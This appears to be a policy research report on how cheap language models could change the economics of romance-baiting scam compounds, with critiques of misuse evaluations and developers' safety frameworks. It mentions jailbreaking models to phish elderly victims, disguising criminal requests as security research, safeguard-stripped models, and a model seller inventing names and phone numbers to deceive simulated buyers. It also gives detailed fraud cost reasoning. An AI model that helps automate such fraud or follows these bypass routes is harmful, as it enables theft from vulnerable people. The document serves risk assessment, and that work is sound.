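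Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, found the same click rate, 54%, for emails written by human experts and fully automated ones, compared with 12% in a control group. But they divided 101 people among four groups, so each rate comes from only about 25 people. The result is compatible with a true difference of 25 percentage points between expert and automated emails, in either direction.

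How well a model compares with a person therefore depends on the person's skill. The small models did worse than a phishing expert, while larger ones did better than university employees who had six hours of training. Most chat workers in a compound arrive with no experience and copy from scripts, so they are probably closer in skill to the university employees.

A click also does not necessarily lead to a loss. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and 12 of them (11%) clicked. They had no human-written emails for comparison. One of the 12, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the payment.

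In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), volunteers talked to an automated phone caller that tried to get personal information from them. According to *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), the caller succeeded "at substantial rates". But the information was fictitious, and people have little reason to guard invented details as carefully as their own. The trial is therefore better evidence that software can carry on a phone conversation than that it could steal someone's money.

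### What a day of conversation costs

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues in 2024 and 2025 that trafficked labour was cheaper than paying for model access. More recent costs suggest this is no longer true of the cheapest models, though it may still be of expensive ones.

Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, measured the cost of short scam conversations with ten current models. One copy of a model offered free garden furniture and asked for a delivery fee in advance, while another copy played the buyer. The 1,200 conversations cost about $18, or 1.5 cents each on average. The cheapest model, which is open-weight (anyone can download it), cost less than 0.1 cents per conversation, but another open-weight model cost about 3 cents. The most expensive, a commercial model, cost 4.1 cents.

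A day of romance-baiting involves much more text than these chats, which usually ended by the third exchange if the buyer paid. Model providers charge by the token, a word or part of a word, and

tokens per day = calls to the model per day × tokens per call.

Gressel and colleagues generated sample romance-baiting dialogues with 30 to 50 messages a day, of which the fraudster's side would send about 20. If each of those takes two model calls, because the software also has to keep notes and decide when to write, that makes about 40 calls a day. Each call has to include the model's false identity, its instructions, notes on earlier days and the latest messages, perhaps 4,000 tokens altogether, so the model would process about 160,000 tokens a day.

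Judging by the length of the prompts, Squire's conversations used about 6,000 tokens each. A day of romance-baiting should therefore cost about 27 times as much as one conversation, or 2 cents with the cheapest model, 45 cents with a mid-priced commercial model and $1.08 with the most expensive.

The phishing study provides a rough check on the 2-cent estimate. Czybik and colleagues used a graphics processor that would rent for about $2 an hour, and their software took about ten seconds to write each email, or roughly half a cent per email. Forty model calls of that length would cost 22 cents. That is well above the estimate, but an email takes much longer to write than a text message, and a large operation could use its processors more efficiently.

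The worker's cost is harder to estimate. If recruitment costs $3,000, the lower of the two amounts survivors said they were billed to leave, and the company spreads it over an 18-month contract, it comes to about $170 a month. Rent on the guarded site adds $50, food $80, wages after fines $200 and a share of the team leader's pay $100, for a total of $600 a month, or $20 a day. The recruitment and rent figures have some evidence behind them, but the others are guesses.

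If the worker keeps 30 conversations going, each one costs 67 cents a day. At 20 messages a day per conversation, the worker sends 600 messages a day, or one every 72 seconds for 12 hours, and few people could do much more than that.

| Who writes the messages | Cost per conversation per day |
|---|---|
| Captive worker | 67¢ |
| Captive worker, recruitment already paid for | 48¢ |
| Captive worker, recruitment already paid for and no wages | 26¢ |
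| Cheapest open-weight model | 2¢ |
| Cheapest open-weight model, with one human checker per 300 conversations | 9¢ |
| Mid-priced commercial model | 45¢ |
| Most expensive commercial model | $1.08 |

### Which assumptions reverse the answer

The cheapest model costs less than the worker in every row of the table. Even if the token estimate is ten times too low, the model would cost 20 cents a day, which is still less than an unpaid captive costs.

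The mid-priced model's advantage is much less certain. A company that holds its workers has already paid to recruit them, so replacing one saves only $430 a month, or 48 cents per conversation per day, which is almost exactly what the model costs. If the company also pays no wages, the worker is clearly cheaper. But companies can sell captives to one another, and a company that could recover the $3,000 recruitment cost that way would have more reason to switch to the model.

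These differences may explain what the insiders said. A manager who compared a commercial model with captives the company already held could easily have found the captives cheaper. Managers who banned Chinese models would also exclude three of the four cheapest models in Squire's test.

The number of chats per worker has little effect on how a worker's cost compares with a model's. A worker with 60 conversations instead of 30 costs half as much per conversation but can send only half as many messages in each. A model that sent equally few messages would also cost about half as much. Per message, the worker costs 3.3 cents, the mid-priced model 2.3 cents and the cheapest model 0.1 cents.

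Human checking can easily cost more than the model itself. A checker who costs as much as a chat worker and oversees 300 conversations adds about 7 cents to each, more than three times the cheapest model's price per conversation. With the mid-priced model, a checker would have to cover more than about 90 conversations for the company to save anything.

For a large operation, the possible savings are still substantial. At 30 conversations each, the roughly 260 chat workers in the Myanmar division would handle 7,800 conversations and cost $156,000 a month. The cheapest model and 26 checkers would cost about $20,000 a month. The difference would pay for several programmers, and some of these companies already employ AI specialists.

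The quality of the conversation could matter more than any of these costs. Suppose, as in the earlier staffing example, that a conversation lasts eight weeks, that 1% of conversations lead to a handover, and that closers succeed with half of those victims. If each victim loses $70,000, the average conversation brings in $350. A worker costs $37 over the eight weeks, while the cheapest model and its checker cost $5. The company saves $32 per conversation, but loses money overall if the switch cuts the handover rate by more than about 9%, from 1% to below 0.91%.

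By the same reasoning, even the most expensive model, which costs more than the worker, would be worth buying if it increased handovers by about 7% and the closers had time for the extra victims. For a company that steals large sums, the persuasiveness of a model or person therefore matters more than the price.

Replacing the worker makes more financial sense when victims lose less. If the average loss were $8,600, as in the Scam Empire call centres, each conversation would bring in only $43, and the worker's cost of $37 would use up most of it. A company could then switch to the cheapest model and make more profit even if it lost three quarters of its handovers.

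### The work that still needs people

Companies still need people for live video. Gressel and colleagues allowed only text in their experiment, so the volunteers couldn't ask for a video call, an obvious way to check who a stranger is. One insider said his team shared a laptop with face-swapping software for such calls, so they could use one false identity on several victims at once.

One performer can therefore serve many conversations. If every victim wanted a ten-minute call each week, a performer working 12 hours a day could make about 500 calls a week. The division's 7,800 conversations would then need about 16 performers, compared with 260 chat workers. Companies may need even fewer performers as AI-generated video improves.

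Companies have less reason to automate closing, because the labour is cheap compared with the money at stake. Suppose a closer earns $5,000 a month and handles five victims at a time, for about a month each, which comes to $1,000 per victim. If half of the victims pay $70,000, each one who reaches the closer brings in $35,000 on average. Free software that cut the success rate from 50% to 48% would save the $1,000 but lose $1,400 in expected payments. Gressel and colleagues likewise expect people to keep doing the closing even if software takes over the earlier stages.

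In Squire's test, models got other models, playing the buyer, to send money in 61% of conversations. But the fee was at most $70 and the buyer's instructions described the exchange as a simulation, so we can't infer from this how often a real person would pay, let alone pay thousands of dollars.

Suspicious victims are another reason to keep people involved. Three of the four kinds of simulated buyer paid in about 90% of the conversations in which the model kept selling. The fourth kind wanted proof that the seller was a real, traceable person, and paid in only 21%. When that buyer did pay, it was often because the model had invented a name or phone number. The simulated buyer couldn't call the number, but a real one could, so the fraudsters would need a person or an automated system to answer.

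The volunteers who texted for a week were easier to reassure. Some suspected they were talking to AI, but nearly all of them accepted the program's denials and excuses. After the researchers revealed that one partner had been a program, 20 of the 22 volunteers identified it, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. But people couldn't pick out the program through hindsight alone, so it must have left real clues that they had explained away. People who expect to meet chatbots online might notice such clues sooner.

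That kind of suspicion also hurts human fraudsters. In the donation experiment, Maier and colleagues promised participants that there would be no deception, yet only 64% of those who talked to a human adviser believed the adviser was human. If strangers increasingly assume that friendly messages come from machines, a company loses less by using machines, and a person who can appear on video becomes more valuable.

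Software also needs supervision because it doesn't reliably carry out the fraud. In Squire's test, the seller's messages warned the buyer in 63 of the 1,200 conversations, and in another 188 the seller agreed to wait for payment until delivery. A fraud company could choose a model that made these mistakes less often, but it would still want someone to catch them before it lost a valuable victim. With 26 checkers, 16 video performers and the existing 40 or so senior staff, the 300-person division would still employ about 80 people.

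## How much more fraud cheaper conversation would produce

A fraud company that replaces most of its chat workers with software keeps more of what it steals. It steals more only if its closers, bank accounts and launderers can handle extra victims.

### The saving on its own

Suppose a company steals $10 million a year and spends $4 million to do it, leaving its owners $6 million. Chat labour costs $1.2 million, or 30% of spending. Another $2 million varies with the amount stolen, mostly laundering fees and closers' bonuses. The remaining $800,000 covers fixed costs such as rent and protection. These figures are invented, but spending 12% of takings on chat labour is close to the roughly 11% that the earlier estimates for the Myanmar division imply.

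If chat becomes 80% cheaper and the company defrauds the same people as before, then

fall in total costs = chat labour's share of costs × fall in its price = 30% × 80% = 24%.

The company saves $960,000 and its profit rises by 16%, to $6.96 million, while its victims lose the same amount as before. If chat labour made up only 10% of costs, the same fall in its price would cut total costs by 8%.

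The saving matters most to companies that barely make money. A company that steals $10 million but spends $9 million would save $2.16 million and more than triple its profit. Some tenants of the captured compound whose records Reuters examined were behind on their rent, and cheaper chat might have kept companies like them in business. If more companies survive, the total stolen can rise even if no single company steals more.

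### Three possible bottlenecks

If chat labour limits the company's output, cheaper chat lets it steal more until it reaches its next limit. A well-managed company keeps its capacities roughly matched, so it might have room for only 10% more victims. In the earlier four-input example, extra chat staff raised output by 60% before closers ran short. Herley's screening model gives an upper figure because it doesn't include limits on closers or bank accounts. In the earlier example with 100,000 people, an 80% fall in the cost of pursuing someone raises the number of victims from 340 to about 700. The extra victims are harder to find, so the company holds more than six times as many conversations. Its chat bill rises to about $1.5 million despite the lower price.

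If the number of closers is the limit, the company can't defraud more people, but it can select richer victims for the closers. Suppose half of the people ready for a closer are worth $50,000 each on average and the other half $20,000, which gives the $35,000 average used earlier. Cheap chat doubles the number of people who are ready, and managers hand over only those who seem rich. If the managers judge correctly two times in three, the average rises to $40,000 and takings rise by 14%. If they can't tell who is rich, takings don't rise.

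If cash-out is the binding constraint, it limits the total amount of money fraudsters can collect, so finding richer victims doesn't raise takings. Software might still help them collect some payments that now fail. If banks stop one payment in ten and fraudsters can use software to persuade half of those victims to pay in cryptocurrency instead, takings rise by about 6%.

| Binding constraint | Change in money stolen | Change in profit |
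|---|---|---|
| Chat labour | +10% to +100% | +29% to +128% |
| Closers | 0 to +14% | +16% to +31% |
| Cash-out | 0 to +6% | +16% to +23% |

Profit rises faster than the amount stolen in every case, because the company spends less on chat and its fixed costs stay the same. Owners therefore have a reason to automate even where doing so would hardly increase theft.

The top of the chat-labour range is too high for the industry as a whole, because companies compete for the same victims. If two companies work through the same 100,000 people one after the other, the 80% fall in cost raises their combined number of victims by about 63% instead of doubling it.

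Marketplace's *Inside a Cambodian cyber scam compound* (2026) reports that Americans lose an estimated $10 billion a year to Southeast Asian fraud centres. If chat labour limited all of these centres, cheaper conversation would raise those losses by $1 billion to $6.3 billion. The increase would be at most $1.4 billion if closers were the limit and $600 million if cash-out were.

Compounds that take cryptocurrency probably aren't short of ordinary chat workers, who are cheap to recruit, or of launderers, who compete for business. The compounds are more likely to be short of closers, although the crackdowns may have eased that shortage for now. Analysts at Humanity Research Consultancy, a British group, told Le that more people are posting CVs that list experience managing scam teams. Some of these managers can presumably work as closers.

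Suppose, as a guess, that chat labour limits a third of the industry, closers limit half and cash-out limits the rest. Using the midpoint of each range, with 63% as the top of the range for chat labour, gives a rise of about 16% in the total stolen. Different weights could easily halve or double that figure.

### What the fixed chain leaves out

These calculations assume that closers' success rate with victims of a given wealth stays the same. If software prepared victims better and raised that rate from 50% to 55%, takings would rise by 10% with no extra closers. But a company limited by cash-out would gain nothing, because it already has more willing payers than it can collect from.

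Translation lets fraud companies reach people in more countries. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man trafficked to a fraud centre in Myanmar, targeted people in at least 17 countries in a single month, according to ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026). His targets included a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a widowed tailor in Kurdistan. Many people in newly reachable countries have little to steal, so a company that is short of closers has little reason to pursue them. A company that has idle closers, or that runs small frauds without closers, could gain much more from them.

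Translation may help more by letting closers work across languages. Suppose a call centre has five German-speaking closers and five Spanish-speaking ones, and seven Germans and three Spaniards are ready to invest. If each closer handles one person at a time, two of the Germans have to wait. With good live translation, the closers can serve all ten at once instead of eight, or 25% more, without new hires.

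Companies can also spend their savings on whatever now limits them, but a lack of money rarely keeps them from hiring closers. On the earlier assumptions, a closer earns $60,000 a year and brings in about $2.1 million. A company with $6 million in annual profit could already afford many more closers, so if it is short of them, it probably can't find people it trusts. Savings should matter more to small companies that can't pay a good closer's salary until a victim pays.

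A shortage of closers may only delay growth. A company that finds and trains 20% more closers each year has 73% more after three years. But chat workers are cheap, so the company could have hired enough of them to keep pace with its closers, and most of that growth would have happened without AI. The software's effect is only the growth that depends on cheaper or better chat.

### When software asks for the money

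Automated closing would change these estimates more than anything else. The models in Squire's test already carried a simple fraud through to the payment request, at a cost of about 2.5 cents per successful payment. However, the sums were small and the buyers were simulated.

The earlier comparison, in which slightly worse closing cost more than it saved, assumed that a human closer was available. When there are too few closers, some victims who are ready to invest have nobody to close them, so even a poor software closer would add revenue. If it succeeded with 10% of these victims and took $70,000 each time, it would bring in an average of $7,000 for every victim it handled.

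Suppose cheap chat doubles the number of people ready for a closer, and human closers take half of them and succeed with 50%. If software takes the other half and succeeds with 5%, the company steals 10% more than it would with human closers alone. If the software succeeds with 25%, the company steals 50% more. Fraud companies are therefore likely to try automated closing first on the victims their closers have no time for, and cash-out would then limit growth sooner.

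### Fraud without a compound

An automated company has fewer buildings for police to raid and fewer people for them to arrest. By the earlier estimate, a 300-person division could run with about 80 people.

A company that loses its chat workers in a raid also loses their conversations. The Myanmar division's 7,800 conversations, at an average of $350 each, are worth about $2.7 million in expected payments, while recruiting 260 new chat workers at $3,000 each would cost $780,000. If the software ran elsewhere, the company could continue most of those conversations after a raid, as long as its closers had escaped. This is a strong version of Gressel and colleagues' argument that software makes fraud companies harder to raid.

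However, a group of 80 people is still easy to notice. In October 2026, police in Vietnam's Thanh Hoa province charged 88 foreigners and one Vietnamese person over romance scams allegedly run from a hotel that the group had rented since June. Le reports that the group brought its equipment from Cambodia and avoided Vietnamese staff and victims. Police estimate that it took nearly $2 million.

Raids can also make automation more valuable. During Cambodia's crackdown, companies seemed to have more workers than safe places to put them. If safe space is what limits a company, automating the work of 220 people in a 300-person building would free enough room for nearly three more divisions of 80 people each. The company could then expand until it ran short of something else.

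The fraud industry is still building compounds to house workers. ABC News reports that satellite images show at least 25 new ones deep inside Myanmar since the crackdown along the Thai border in late 2025. Anyone who expected software to replace the workers within a year or two would have less reason to build them. But the builders may be landlords who know little about their tenants' plans, and a compound may pay for itself quickly.

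Automated fraud companies still depend on suppliers that can cut them off. SpaceX disabled Starlink satellite internet devices at Myanmar fraud centres after investigators found more than 2,000 there (Ang, 2025, *AI may replace people in Southeast Asia's scam complexes*). Fraudsters still used Starlink in at least 13 of the new compounds between March and May 2026. A model provider could also close a company's account, but a company can avoid this by running a downloaded model.

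### Newcomers without a workforce

Starting a small fraud operation is already cheap. Ngo Minh Hieu, a Vietnamese anti-scam investigator, told Le that a 15-person operation in Vietnam would cost less than $4,000 to set up, because newcomers can now buy every step as a service.

Supporting the staff until the first large payment costs more than set-up. Suppose each person costs $600 a month, as in the earlier estimate for a chat worker, and the group waits three months. Fifteen people then cost $27,000. If the cheapest model replaces 12 of them and handles 360 conversations, the remaining three people and the model cost about $6,000. Including set-up, the group needs about $10,000 instead of $31,000, a big difference for people who can't get a bank loan or outside investors.

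The group still needs someone who can persuade victims to send money, and launderers who won't steal it. In 2023, one user of the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied predicted that if 5,000 members copied a scheme built around an AI-generated influencer, 4,995 would fail. That was one person's guess, but later posts also describe people who finish an AI-assisted project and then can't make money from it.

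Newcomers may do better with small frauds such as the delivery-fee scam that Squire tested, because software can handle the whole conversation and nobody has to close a large deal. But the test left out the work of creating marketplace and payment accounts. If a payment account lasts for ten thefts of $70 each, it brings in $700 before the fraudster must replace it. The supply of accounts could soon limit these newcomers, however little the conversations cost.

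It would also take a lot of newcomers to change the total. Adding 10% to the $10 billion that Americans lose would take 500 groups that each stole $2 million, or 10,000 that each stole $100,000.

### What happens to captive workers

If chat labour is what limits fraud, a company that gives its captives AI tools has reason to keep them all and raise their quotas. If closers are the limit, it needs fewer captives and has to decide what to do with the rest.

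Koorimannil's experience fits the first possibility. He told the Associated Press that he used software built with American AI models to chat with more than 100 people on a typical shift. Supervisors with electric batons patrolled the desks, and he had four days to make each victim fall in love. Records he smuggled out show about 50,000 targets in one month, or more than 1,600 a day, so most could have received little more than an opening message. The software seems to have increased his workload without replacing him.

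Companies can use AI and captive labour together for a long time. OpenAI found that users in the Poipet network, which used ChatGPT in much of its work, also discussed apparent detention and escape attempts.

A company that no longer needs a captive worker can demand a ransom, sell the person to another company or let them go. If many companies automated at once, the price of a chat worker would fall, and ransom would become the main way to profit from one. Some families could then face higher ransom demands or more violence, even as the number of captives fell.

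Workers released without help can also end up back in fraud work. Former workers in Cambodia told the Associated Press that they slept in the streets because the government had banned people from housing them. Ugandan survivors described returnees who had struggled with debt and then gone to Madagascar to work for Chinese scam bosses offering large joining bonuses. Le also reports that voluntary applicants seem to be filling more of the industry's jobs in Cambodia, so trafficking for fraud could decline even without much automation.

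Ling Li, a researcher and co-author of a book on the compounds, worries that automation would weaken the campaign against them. Foreign governments have often applied pressure after one of their citizens was harmed, as when the Chinese actor Wang Xing was kidnapped in Thailand in January 2025. Li told Ang that governments may lose interest if fewer of their citizens are at risk, and that police would find fewer informants.

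The concern about informants is well founded. Most of the 145 insiders interviewed by Gressel, Li and colleagues were low-level workers, and a company run by a dozen willing partners would produce few such witnesses. The concern about lost interest probably applies most to countries whose citizens are trafficked more often than they are defrauded. The United States would still have reason to act because of its $10 billion a year in losses.

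Stephanie Baroud, a criminal intelligence analyst at INTERPOL, expects trafficking networks to find other uses for the people they recruit. "We cannot really say that AI will end trafficking," Baroud told Ang. The networks would still have their recruiters, forged job offers and corrupt border officials.

Li and Baroud could both be right, since Li is mainly concerned with enforcement and Baroud with the traffickers. Li's view would gain support if sanctions and rescue efforts declined while fraud losses stayed high, and Baroud's would if police found known fraud recruiters sending people into other kinds of forced work.

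### Rapid automation or gradual intensification

Gressel and colleagues expect fraud companies to automate the chat stages completely. Chat work is scripted, and software can stop at the point where a human closer takes over. Once one company raised its profits this way, competitors would copy it. Insiders described cost as a barrier, but that no longer applies to the cheapest models. Raids add to the pressure to automate, because a large captive workforce is hard to hide.

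Hughes and colleagues expect AI to intensify cybercrime without transforming it. Cybercriminals rarely invent technology and usually adapt tools that ordinary businesses have already made reliable. Administration, cashing out and dealing with customers hold most of them back, and automated schemes still need people to check the results and avoid bans. Forum members usually start selling a useful tool soon after they discover it, but Hughes and colleagues found no market for AI services that automate cashing out or run criminal servers.

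Delay alone may not keep the change gradual. Forum members began to adopt Claude widely for coding in January 2026, around the same time as ordinary software firms. Hughes and colleagues think new criminal markets are likely to emerge once businesses succeed in automating whole tasks with AI agents. If criminals adopt agents as quickly as they adopted coding tools, fraud companies could soon have reliable software to adapt.

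The two groups also studied different criminals. A lack of AI tools for sale on open forums is weak evidence about whether scam compounds use AI, since a compound could build its own tools.

Gressel and colleagues could also both be right about the jobs and be consistent with Hughes and colleagues, who expect limited change in the business. If closers are the bottleneck, a compound could replace every chat worker and still steal at most 14% more, at least until software can close deals too.

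| What to watch | Would favour rapid automation | Would favour gradual intensification |
|---|---|---|
| Raided sites | Few chat workers, but takings as high as before | Large teams of chat workers using AI tools |
| Job adverts | Fewer for chat workers, while those for closers and video performers hold up | Steady demand for chat workers |
| Forum sales | Software that runs whole conversations, with buyers who keep paying for it | Mostly accounts, scripts and translation |
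| Losses | A sharp rise while the workforce shrinks | Growth close to the earlier trend |

Most of the evidence suggests that fraud would intensify gradually. Koorimannil's centre used AI to give a captive more people to talk to, the Poipet network was still advertising for chat workers, and new compounds are under construction in Myanmar. Some of this evidence may be out of date, because the cheapest models have only recently become cheaper than captive labour and companies need time to reorganize.

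Job adverts could show a change sooner than loss figures, which lag by months. Moses Ngeth, the Cambodian security analyst, has examined 4,991 adverts posted on Telegram between 2023 and 2026. A sustained fall in the share of adverts for chat workers, with no similar fall for closers or models, would suggest that software was taking over the conversations.

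## What this means for testing whether AI models help fraudsters

Most tests of how AI could help fraudsters cover one part of the job, usually writing or conversation. A model could do that part very well and still not increase the amount stolen, because the fraudster is short of something else. To estimate uplift, meaning how much more a wrongdoer can achieve with the model, a tester has to know who the fraudster is and what limits them.

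### What the current tests measure

In a refusal test, researchers ask a model to help with a crime and grade its answer. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) describes one that Mai, Gausen and colleagues ran on 14 models for the UK government's AI Security Institute. They wrote requests about romance scams, identity theft and CEO impersonation, in which a fraudster poses as an executive to get an employee to send money. Each scenario had six stages, from planning to scaling up, with two fixed requests per stage. Some versions stated the criminal purpose and others disguised it, for example as security research.

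Another model graded the 20,088 answers from 1 to 6. On the scale for usable material, 88.5% scored 1 (a refusal) or 2 (generic information), and 5.6% scored 4 or higher, meaning a fraudster could use the material immediately. Disguising the purpose raised the average score by 0.86 points. Two of the models had been retrained to remove their safeguards, and 22.5% of their answers scored 4 or higher.

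Mai and colleagues conclude that current models provide little information that helps fraudsters unless the fraudsters work hard to get around the safeguards. That may well be right, but scam compounds rarely lack information. The insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT mostly to translate and polish messages, and there is no obvious reason for a model to refuse such requests. A test of whether models supply criminal know-how therefore misses most of this work.

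The test has no stage for receiving or laundering money. Its requests stayed the same whatever the model answered. A real fraudster would rephrase after a refusal, so the scores probably understate what a persistent user could get. A second scale measures access to information. For that scale, experts judged what a web search would have found, but nobody ran the searches, which could bias its scores in either direction.

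Mai and colleagues also varied the fraudster described in the requests, from a lone person with few technical skills to an organized group, and this hardly changed the scores. But similar answers can be far more useful to a syndicate than to a novice, because only the syndicate already has closers and launderers.

Persuasion tests measure whether people trust a model or do what it asks, which is closer to the chat worker's job. In the week-long texting trial, for example, volunteers trusted a program more than a person. But these tests leave out the payment, and in the donation experiment people gave no more money to the adviser they trusted more.

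In a third method, researchers give some people a model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how well the two groups do. Researchers already run such uplift studies for hacking. The fraud trials described earlier mostly compare a model with a person, which shows whether a company could replace a chat worker but not how much better a beginner would do with a model's help. Researchers could test this by asking beginners to prepare and run a simulated investment fraud on consenting volunteers, with half of the beginners using a model. Even that trial would have to stop before anyone moved stolen money.

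Threat reports from OpenAI and Anthropic describe real fraudsters, including some who handle money, but they have no comparison group. A report that a gang used ChatGPT therefore can't show how much the gang would have stolen without it. Mai and colleagues add that incident reports in general rarely identify the model or explain how existing defences performed.

### Why safety frameworks mostly leave fraud out

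AI developers publish frameworks that list the dangers they test for and the level of danger that requires stronger safeguards. Fraud usually falls below that level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Americans reported losing $17.7 billion to cyber-enabled fraud in 2025, so a model that doubled those losses would still cause far less damage than the framework covers.

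OpenAI also requires that the harm be impossible to cause at the same scale or cost with older tools, and that it be immediate or impossible to remedy. Automated fraud might meet both criteria, since it is cheaper than older fraud and victims seldom recover laundered money, but it fails the severity criterion. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because persuasion risks didn't meet the criteria, and handles them through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

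OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* has a much lower threshold for severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI (2026) announced the document in May as an explanation of how the company meets legal requirements, and said that the older framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The average victim of the Jinbei scheme lost $70,000, so it would take more than 14,000 such victims to reach $1 billion. A syndicate might defraud that many people over several years, but one at a time, and OpenAI doesn't explain whether that could count as one incident.

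This document also covers "harmful manipulation", which OpenAI defines as the strategic distortion of human behaviour. The examples are election interference and other campaigns to sway public opinion, though romance-baiting also seems to fit the definition. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also concentrate on dangers other than fraud. The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concern chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage their developers' work, and automated research. Anthropic handles other harms through its usage policy and research on social impacts. A separate compliance framework covers harmful manipulation, according to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*. Anthropic has also considered how models that operate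 banking software could enable fraud, as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic's New AI Harm Framework Invites Risk Nuance to Today's Models* reports. Google DeepMind's misuse categories are weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025).

The European Union's code of practice leaves more decisions to the companies. Companies that sign it must set measurable thresholds for every systemic risk they identify, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). OpenAI wrote its newer framework partly to comply with the code and did not list fraud as a separate category.

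A high threshold makes sense because crossing it can delay a release or trigger expensive security measures, and because withholding one company's model would do little to stop fraudsters who can download another. But a threshold based on single disasters misses harm that builds up through thousands of small thefts. A 16% rise in theft, the rough estimate given earlier, would cost Americans about $1.6 billion a year from Southeast Asian fraud centres alone. Developers could measure that effect without handling fraud risks as strictly as biological weapons risks.

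### Two methods to build on

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out six steps for judging the danger of releasing a model that anyone can download. The assessor identifies the threat and the people behind it, establishes how much of the harm already happens, and lists the existing defences. The assessor then looks for evidence of marginal risk, the harm that the model would add to this baseline. Finally, the assessor considers how easily defenders could respond and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

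Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. One of the seven, on spear-phishing (deceptive emails tailored to the recipient), used models to generate messages aimed at more than 600 British members of parliament but did not consider existing defences or show any marginal risk. An email filter can block a deceptive message whether a person or a model wrote it, and a bank can stop a suspicious transfer no matter who talked the customer into it.

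How much a model helps fraudsters depends heavily on the baseline. A new chat model might save a fraud company most of its payroll compared with having no AI, but almost nothing compared with the best model the company can already download. The first comparison estimates how much AI helps fraudsters, while the second is more useful to a developer deciding whether to release one more model. If developers make only the second comparison, each release can look harmless while the combined effect keeps growing.

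OpenAI has used marginal risk more narrowly. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The six steps don't include a way to work out which part of a crime limits the total. Google DeepMind has tried to do this for hacking. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) collect typical attacks, find the stages that take the most work and money, test a model on those stages and estimate how much work and money it saves. To find these stages, ten of Google's security experts estimated the resources needed to repeat 13 major attacks without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues call any stage that takes at least 10% of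 the resources a bottleneck. The largest was building the tools for the attack, which took about 36% on average.

A stage's share of the cost, like a compound's payroll, doesn't show whether the stage is the binding constraint. The 10% rule can therefore count a stage with spare capacity as a bottleneck and miss a low-cost stage that nobody can replace.

Cost shares are much more informative when the same people do every stage in turn, because they can spend time saved at one stage on the others. If a hacking team spends 36% of its time building tools and a model takes over that work, the team can carry out 1/0.64, or about 1.56, times as many attacks. Three friends running a scam from a flat can also shift their time this way, but a compound with separate departments can't easily use a chat worker's spare hour for laundering.

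Developers' thresholds for other dangers now use similar reasoning. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. It reaches Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier. Testers could assess fraud the same way, with a lower bar for severity.

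### Building a fraud assessment

The assessor would start by choosing which type of fraudster to consider. A syndicate has separate departments, so the assessor needs to know the capacity of each one. In a small group that shares the work, the hours spent on each task matter more. For a novice, the assessor would first check whether there is any step the novice can't do at all.

The baseline should include the help that each fraudster already has. Hughes and colleagues found that newcomers to cybercrime learn a great deal from other people in its communities and value those connections as much as the knowledge. A model that explains how a scam works may therefore replace advice that a novice could already get for free.

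Novices seem likely to lack whole steps of a fraud. Of the 50,761 accounts that Sundriyal and colleagues studied on the dark-web forum Dread, 71.6% posted about only one of the six stages of fraud. The communities for banks and cash-out shared less than a third as many members as chance would predict. These figures overstate how specialized fraudsters are, because many accounts posted only briefly and some people may use several accounts. Still, someone who learns one step on Dread will probably have to buy the others or find partners.

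The assessor then measures how much the model raises capacity at each step, in units that reflect success. For chat, this means counting the victims who become ready for a closer each month. A worker who sends three times as many messages doesn't triple this number if a larger share of victims lose interest.

Finally, the assessor works out how the steps combine. If c is a step's capacity without the model and m is the multiple by which the model raises it, then for a syndicate

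uplift = min(m × c across all steps) ÷ min(c across all steps) − 1.

Often nobody will know which step binds. The assessor can then calculate the uplift for each possibility and weight it by how likely that possibility is:

expected uplift = sum of (probability that a step binds × uplift if it does).

Each uplift in this sum has to be capped at the point where another bottleneck takes over. Otherwise, a model that triples chat capacity would seem to triple theft whenever chat was the bottleneck, even if the next bottleneck allowed only a smaller increase.

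### One model and two fraud groups

Suppose a fraud syndicate runs a call centre that takes card and bank payments. Each month it has enough leads for 1,000 paying victims, enough chat staff for 260 and enough closers for 320, but its payment channels can handle only 200. If a model tripled the syndicate's chat output and did nothing else, chat capacity would rise to 780, but the syndicate would still defraud 200 people a month.

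The small group has five people who work a total of 1,000 hours a month. For each paying victim, the group spends 80 hours on chat (including chats with people who never pay), ten on closing, and ten on finding leads and arranging payments. At 100 hours per victim, it defrauds ten people a month. The model cuts the 80 hours of chat to about 27, so each victim takes 47 hours and the group can defraud 21 people a month. That is still fewer than the 25 people whose payments the group's accounts can take.

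| | Syndicate | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Victims a month without the model | 200 | 10 |
| Victims a month with the model | 200 | 21 |
| Limit on payments, in victims a month | 200 | 25 |
| Stolen a month without the model, at $8,600 each | $1.72 million | $86,000 |
| Stolen a month with the model, at $8,600 each | $1.72 million | $184,000 |
| Uplift | 0% | 114% |

The model more than doubles what the small group steals but adds only about $98,000 a month. The combined gains of about 18 such groups would equal what the syndicate steals without the model. The assessor should therefore report the increase in dollars as well as in percent, and estimate how many groups of each kind exist.

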